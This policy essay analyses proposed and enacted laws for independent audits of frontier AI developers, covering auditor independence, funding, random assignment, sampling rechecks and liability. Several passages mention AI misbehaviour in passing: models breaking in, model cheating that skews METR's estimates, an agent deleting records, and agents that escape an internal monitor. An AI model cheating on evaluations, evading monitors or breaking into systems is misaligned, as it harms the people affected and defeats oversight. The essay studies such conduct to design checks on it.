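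All large developers would need the auditor, but only "very large" ones would need the verifier. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentary arguing for changes to the bill, gives the threshold as more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), each very large developer would hire its own verifier, so the client would still choose who verifies it.

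The bill may not pass soon. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, wrote on 1 December that the new majority's AI policy was still unclear. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, prefers mandatory government review and has said that third-party audits alone are not enough.

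Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The Illinois audits may therefore never take place in their present form.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

Nobody has yet carried out an audit under any of these laws, but New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of hiring software since July 2023. An employer that screens candidates with such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, for example, the ratio is 0.75, but the law doesn't set a minimum ratio for passing.

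Few employers published anything at first. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does.

The city did little to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these tools in two years. The agency had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

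Illinois has avoided the worst of these mistakes. Its rules rely on computing power and revenue, which are much easier to check than whether software "substantially" assists a manager. From January 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement, and the state will publish a list of those that have. There are so few of these developers that officials should notice a missing report without waiting for a complaint. But developers still decide what their frameworks promise and what to redact, so officials will need to read the reports as well as check that they were filed.

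### How much an audit can prove

A reader also needs to know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this.

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's word, and covers risks across the whole company.
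- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

Suppose a developer claims that it monitors every AI agent working inside the company. One auditor might test the monitor on records that the developer supplied. A second, more independent auditor might look for agents that the monitor missed by comparing its logs with records of which computers were running. A third, seeking to rule out deception, would also have to confirm that nobody had altered either set of records. All three might report that the claim was true, but their reports would deserve very different levels of trust.

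SB 315 requires auditors to describe their methods and the information they reviewed, so an expert could work out the level of assurance. The state could help other readers by having auditors state that level on the first page. But it should be wary of demanding a higher level than the tests can support. A second engineer in Gujarat could check a pollution reading by measuring the same smoke, whereas METR's estimates of one model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating.

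AI audits also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and suggest that it should lapse automatically when its main assumptions no longer hold. An Illinois report has no such expiry, but an auditor could add one, for example by stating that a conclusion holds only until the developer deploys a new model or switches off a named monitor.

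Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that could gain from compulsory audits, including Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. The claim that the industry needs more audits therefore deserves as much scrutiny as it would if it came from an accounting firm. These affiliations are no reason to reject the levels, which would make a weak audit easier to recognise.

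### Who should pay

Illinois lets the developer pay the auditor but forbids any fee that depends on the result. It also forbids the developer and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other. These rules stop an auditor from earning more for passing the developer, but a strict auditor can still lose next year's fee.

Koivula and Tlaie want independent funding for assessments of AI, partly because of Andersen's failure at Enron. A central fund would provide this. In Illinois, SB 315 already makes each large developer pay a share of the state's costs of running the act, and the legislature could extend that charge to cover audits. If six developers each needed a $5 million audit, and rechecking the work cost another fifth, the total would be $36 million, or $6 million each if split equally. That is at most 1.2 per cent of a covered developer's revenue.

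Most of the evidence for central funding comes from schemes that changed other things too. The Gujarat experiment combined it with random assignment, back-checks and pay tied to accuracy, and the Bangladesh Accord combined it with published reports and binding arbitration. In the labour audits that Short and colleagues studied, having the supplier pay made only a modest difference. A central fund is therefore worth having, but it would achieve little if developers still chose their auditors.

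A fund with six contributors would also differ from the PCAOB's, which draws on many listed companies. A developer that pays a sixth of the money has a strong reason to lobby over who runs the fund and what it buys. Officials may have their own interests if their government uses the models being audited. The law should therefore fix the charge and keep decisions about individual audits away from elected officials.

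Insurers could pay instead. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), Miles Brundage, lead author of the assurance levels, describes insurers as one group that might push developers towards independent audits. But Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that insurers cannot easily cover catastrophic AI risks until trusted outsiders assess them. If both are right, a law may have to require the first audits before insurers will ask for more.

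Fire insurers backed UL because they paid for fire damage, but that model does not transfer well to catastrophes. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $50 billion and has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and an audit would halve that chance. The audit is worth $250 million a year to society. But if the developer's policy pays out at most $500 million, the audit saves the insurer only $2.5 million a year, so the insurer would not buy it if it cost $5 million a year. Insurers of frontier AI also have very few losses to learn from, whereas fire insurers could see from thousands of fires which heaters were dangerous.

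Insurers may still be useful payers for smaller and more frequent harms, such as an AI agent that deletes a customer's records. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments clarify which AI risks insurers may exclude, and require the developers they buy from to carry explicit cover. Higher coverage limits would give insurers more reason to care about an audit's quality, though no private policy is likely to cover the worst cases in full.

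### Who should choose the auditor

Under SB 315, the developer chooses its auditor and can change it every year. The duty to publish begins only when the developer receives the audit report. A developer that learned of unfavourable findings during an audit could apparently end the contract, hire another auditor and publish only the second report. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that would prevent developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. Illinois could partly prevent this by requiring developers to register each engagement before work starts and explain publicly why any engagement ended early.

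Random assignment would do more, and it has the best evidence of any single rule on auditor selection, although Gujarat tested it as part of a package of changes. It is harder to run for frontier AI because there are so few developers and competent auditors. Gujarat could randomly assign hundreds of plants across many audit firms. With six developers and four auditors, for example, conflicts of interest might leave only one or two eligible auditors for each developer.

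A developer might create those conflicts on purpose. If the rules exclude any auditor with a business tie to the developer, the developer could remove the strictest auditor from the draw by giving it a small consulting contract. To prevent this, the state could bar every auditor in the pool from selling other services to any covered developer. The auditors would lose some income, which is another reason to pay them well from a central fund.

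The state should probably assign auditors for several years at a time. An auditor needs months to learn how a developer trains and monitors its models, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for work like this. A fixed three-year term that the developer cannot end early would let the auditor use what it learned in the first year. A new auditor should then take over, since long relationships seem to make auditors more lenient.

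California's rules on personal conflicts are more detailed than Illinois's. Under AB 1405, an auditor may not check systems that it designed or ran for the client. It also may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was a client employee with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Individual auditors may not seek a job with the client during the audit. The legislature dropped an earlier provision that also barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, so they can start job talks the day after the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for moves in both directions between auditor and client.

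Licensed accountants satisfy California's independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. This spares them from following two sets of rules, but those standards were developed for financial accounts. The state should check that they cover conflicts of interest that matter more in AI, such as an auditor's need for early access to models.

### What the auditor, the state and the public may see

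SB 315 improves on the developers' voluntary agreements most by giving auditors a legal right of access. The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. A developer cannot lawfully withhold a relevant document because it dislikes the auditor's last report.

However, the act refers to "materials" and does not mention interviews with staff. It protects employees who report dangers or violations to state and federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it does not cover reports to the auditor. After OpenAI dismissed a researcher who says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, other employees may reasonably want written protection for speaking to an auditor. The legislature could provide it by extending the act's protection to reports made to the auditor.

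The act does not expressly entitle state officials to an unredacted audit report. The developer must send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and if they ask for access to the report, the developer again needs to provide only a redacted version. The act exempts any unredacted report in their possession from public records requests, so its drafters evidently thought that officials might obtain one. The attorney general could perhaps do so through a lawsuit or other legal powers.

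The developer makes the redactions. It must keep the full text and describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows, but the act does not give the auditor a right to object in public. METR has that right under its voluntary agreement with Anthropic, so the law is weaker here than an existing arrangement. Giving officials the full report would do developers little harm, because the exemption from public records requests is already in place. Officials could then check whether a redaction hid a trade secret or just an embarrassing failure.

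Secrecy limits testing as well as publication. An evaluator who tests a model through its developer's systems usually has to hand over the test questions, and the developer could then train its next model to answer them. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but it would need the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Developers guard these because anyone who stole them could run the model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation (2025)* describes this as a problem of mutual privacy, since each side has information it does not want the other to see.

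Engineers may be able to solve part of this problem. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a "double blind" trial in August, led by Andrew Trask of the nonprofit OpenMined, which aimed to keep both the test questions and the model confidential. The trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model, so it does not show that the method works for a developer's most valuable model. The trial also dealt only with test questions, so an auditor would still need access to people and documents to learn whether a developer follows its own rules.

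### Whether verifiers should compete

SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act both draw on a model that Fathom, an AI policy nonprofit, has promoted for two years. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which the government sets safety outcomes, licensed verifiers compete to check whether AI systems achieve them, and developers volunteer for verification in return for a trusted signal and more legal certainty.

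Competition could be useful because nobody yet knows the best way to test a frontier model. A law that fixed one method in 2026 might be obsolete by 2028. Rival verifiers could try different methods, and the government could revoke a verifier's licence when its work "does not hold up in the field" (Fathom, 2026).

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl objects that verifiers would compete on speed and cost instead. Developers want quick, cheap approval, and some of their customers may too, because neither group would suffer all the harm from a disaster. He compares the verifiers to credit rating agencies before 2008, which kept their government approval while giving top ratings to bad securities. He also doubts that governments will punish a large verifier, noting that an accountant for the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX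 paid a fine of just $745,000.

The evidence from other industries mostly supports Scholl when clients choose the verifier. New York garages passed slightly more cars when they had rivals nearby, and ratings may have become less accurate where Fitch grew, although researchers dispute this. Fathom's answer is the threat of losing a licence, which depends on the government noticing that a verifier has failed.

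Judging verifiers by their clients' catastrophes could take decades, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose two verifiers have five clients each. The careful verifier's clients each have a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe in a given year, and the lenient verifier's clients each have a 1 per cent chance. After ten years, the careful verifier has a 78 per cent chance of a spotless record, and the lenient one has a 61 per cent chance. A regulator that waited for catastrophes would probably learn little about which verifier to trust.

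Smaller incidents would give faster feedback if regulators heard about them. Freedman and Hadfield, who support the licensing model, point out that the public learned about the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models only because the companies chose to disclose them. Anthropic had not noticed the break-ins by its models at the time. SB 315 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but its definition mostly covers incidents that cause injury, large losses or markedly higher catastrophic risk. That definition may exclude many of the near misses that would reveal a lenient verifier.

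A regulator could assign verifiers at random and still make them compete, by giving the more accurate ones better odds. Scholl argues that random assignment would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve verifiers' methods, which is true if every verifier gets the same amount of work whatever its quality. But if rechecks showed that one of three verifiers was the most accurate, the regulator could give it a 50% chance of getting each assignment and the others 25% each. Verifiers would then compete to satisfy the regulator instead of the client, much as auditors in Gujarat competed for the accuracy bonus. With only a handful of audits a year, the regulator would have to average results over several years to avoid rewarding luck.

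Supporters and critics also disagree about how many verifiers there can be. Freedman and Hadfield think much of the talent already exists at groups such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, and at cybersecurity and accounting firms. But several of these groups rely on developers for access, and a financial auditor cannot learn to assess an AI model's training in a few weeks. Amuse on X warns that a shortage of licensed verifiers could delay new developers for months. Under the bill, Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, would review the market's capacity, barriers to entry and independence every year.

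Even a registry can keep small auditors out if its fees are high. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cites an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year to run an earlier version of the state's registry. If 50 auditors split that cost equally, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which a small nonprofit might not be able to afford. The final law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme but does not require them to cover all of it, so the state could charge small auditors less.

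### Rechecking a sample of claims

None of the three state laws requires anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's work. California's agency can investigate an auditor after a complaint, but New York City's experience suggests complaints will be rare. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

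The body could not copy Gujarat by rechecking a fifth of all audits, because with six audits a year it would recheck about one. It could recheck some of the claims in every audit instead. Suppose an auditor verifies 200 claims, such as "the monitor covers all internal use of the model", and wrongly accepts 10 that are false. A second team then rechecks 20 of the 200, chosen at random. The chance that its sample includes none of the false claims is:

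(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) ≈ 0.34

So the chance of sampling at least one false claim is about 66 per cent, but the second team also has to recognise it as false. If the team recognises false claims 80 per cent of the time, its chance of catching at least one falls to about 57 per cent. If it recognises them only half the time, the chance is about 40 per cent. Immature tests therefore weaken the back-check as well as the original audit.

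The team would have to recheck 51 claims, about a quarter of the total, to have a 95 per cent chance of sampling at least one of the 10. If only one false claim matters, a random sample of 20 would include it just 10 per cent of the time.

The team can deal with this by always rechecking the most important claims. If it rechecks the 10 most important and another 10 at random, it is certain to check any false claim in the first group. If one of the 10 false claims is in that group, the chance that the random sample includes at least one of the other nine falls to about 39 per cent, but that may be acceptable. Auditors usually should not know which findings will be rechecked, but here the public benefits if they take special care over the most dangerous claims.

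Illinois would have to change one rule to make this possible. SB 315 lets a developer restrict auditors from taking notes or keeping copies, so a second team may be left without evidence to recheck. California's AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documents behind their results for ten years. Developers worried about leaks could store a sealed copy on their own premises if the auditor can later confirm that nobody has altered it.

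### What happens when an audit fails

Illinois's penalties apply to the developer and are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for them. If an audit costs $5 million and a court treats a missed audit as a single violation, a developer that cared only about money would skip it. Bad publicity would probably deter most developers, but the fine should still exceed the cost of complying. Under the FRONTIER Act, which sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, the fine could exceed $5 million within a week.

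SB 315 sets no penalty for the auditor, even though a lead auditor must sign the report and certify its results. It gives victims no new right to sue but preserves their existing rights, so an injured person might still bring an ordinary negligence claim. A court would then have to decide what the auditor owed to someone who never hired it, a similar question to the one that women with PIP implants spent more than a decade pursuing in litigation.

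Even a quick court could not make most auditors pay for the full damage of a catastrophe. If an auditor has $20 million and its carelessness contributes to $1 billion of damage, the victims can recover at most 2 per cent of their losses from it. If such a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening, the auditor's expected loss is only $200,000, which may be less than it saves by skipping work. Unlimited liability might merely persuade small, competent groups to leave the work to large firms with better lawyers. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, which would protect auditors who work in good faith and follow established best practice.

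A safe harbour should depend on steps that someone can check. The rules could list the records an auditor must compare and the tests it must run, and impose moderate fines for leaving any out, whether or not harm follows. A second team could discover an omission within months. This would suit AI better than waiting for a disaster, as long as the regulator updates the list often enough to keep it useful.

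Lawmakers must also decide how far an audit protects the developer in court. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes earlier versions of the bill, one of which would have given the developer of a certified model a defence against claims for injury or damage. A later version would have required courts to presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows an approved standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

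The weaker rule will probably attract fewer developers, because Fathom's model relies on legal certainty to persuade them to volunteer. But the presumption would have made a lenient audit much more valuable to them. If a certificate improved a developer's chance of winning a $1 billion lawsuit by 20 percentage points, it would be worth $200 million in that case alone, far more than any verifier's fee. California has no back-checks and lets clients choose their verifiers, so its legislature was probably right to let the court decide how much weight to give an audit. A state that assigned verifiers and rechecked their work could more safely offer developers a larger reward.
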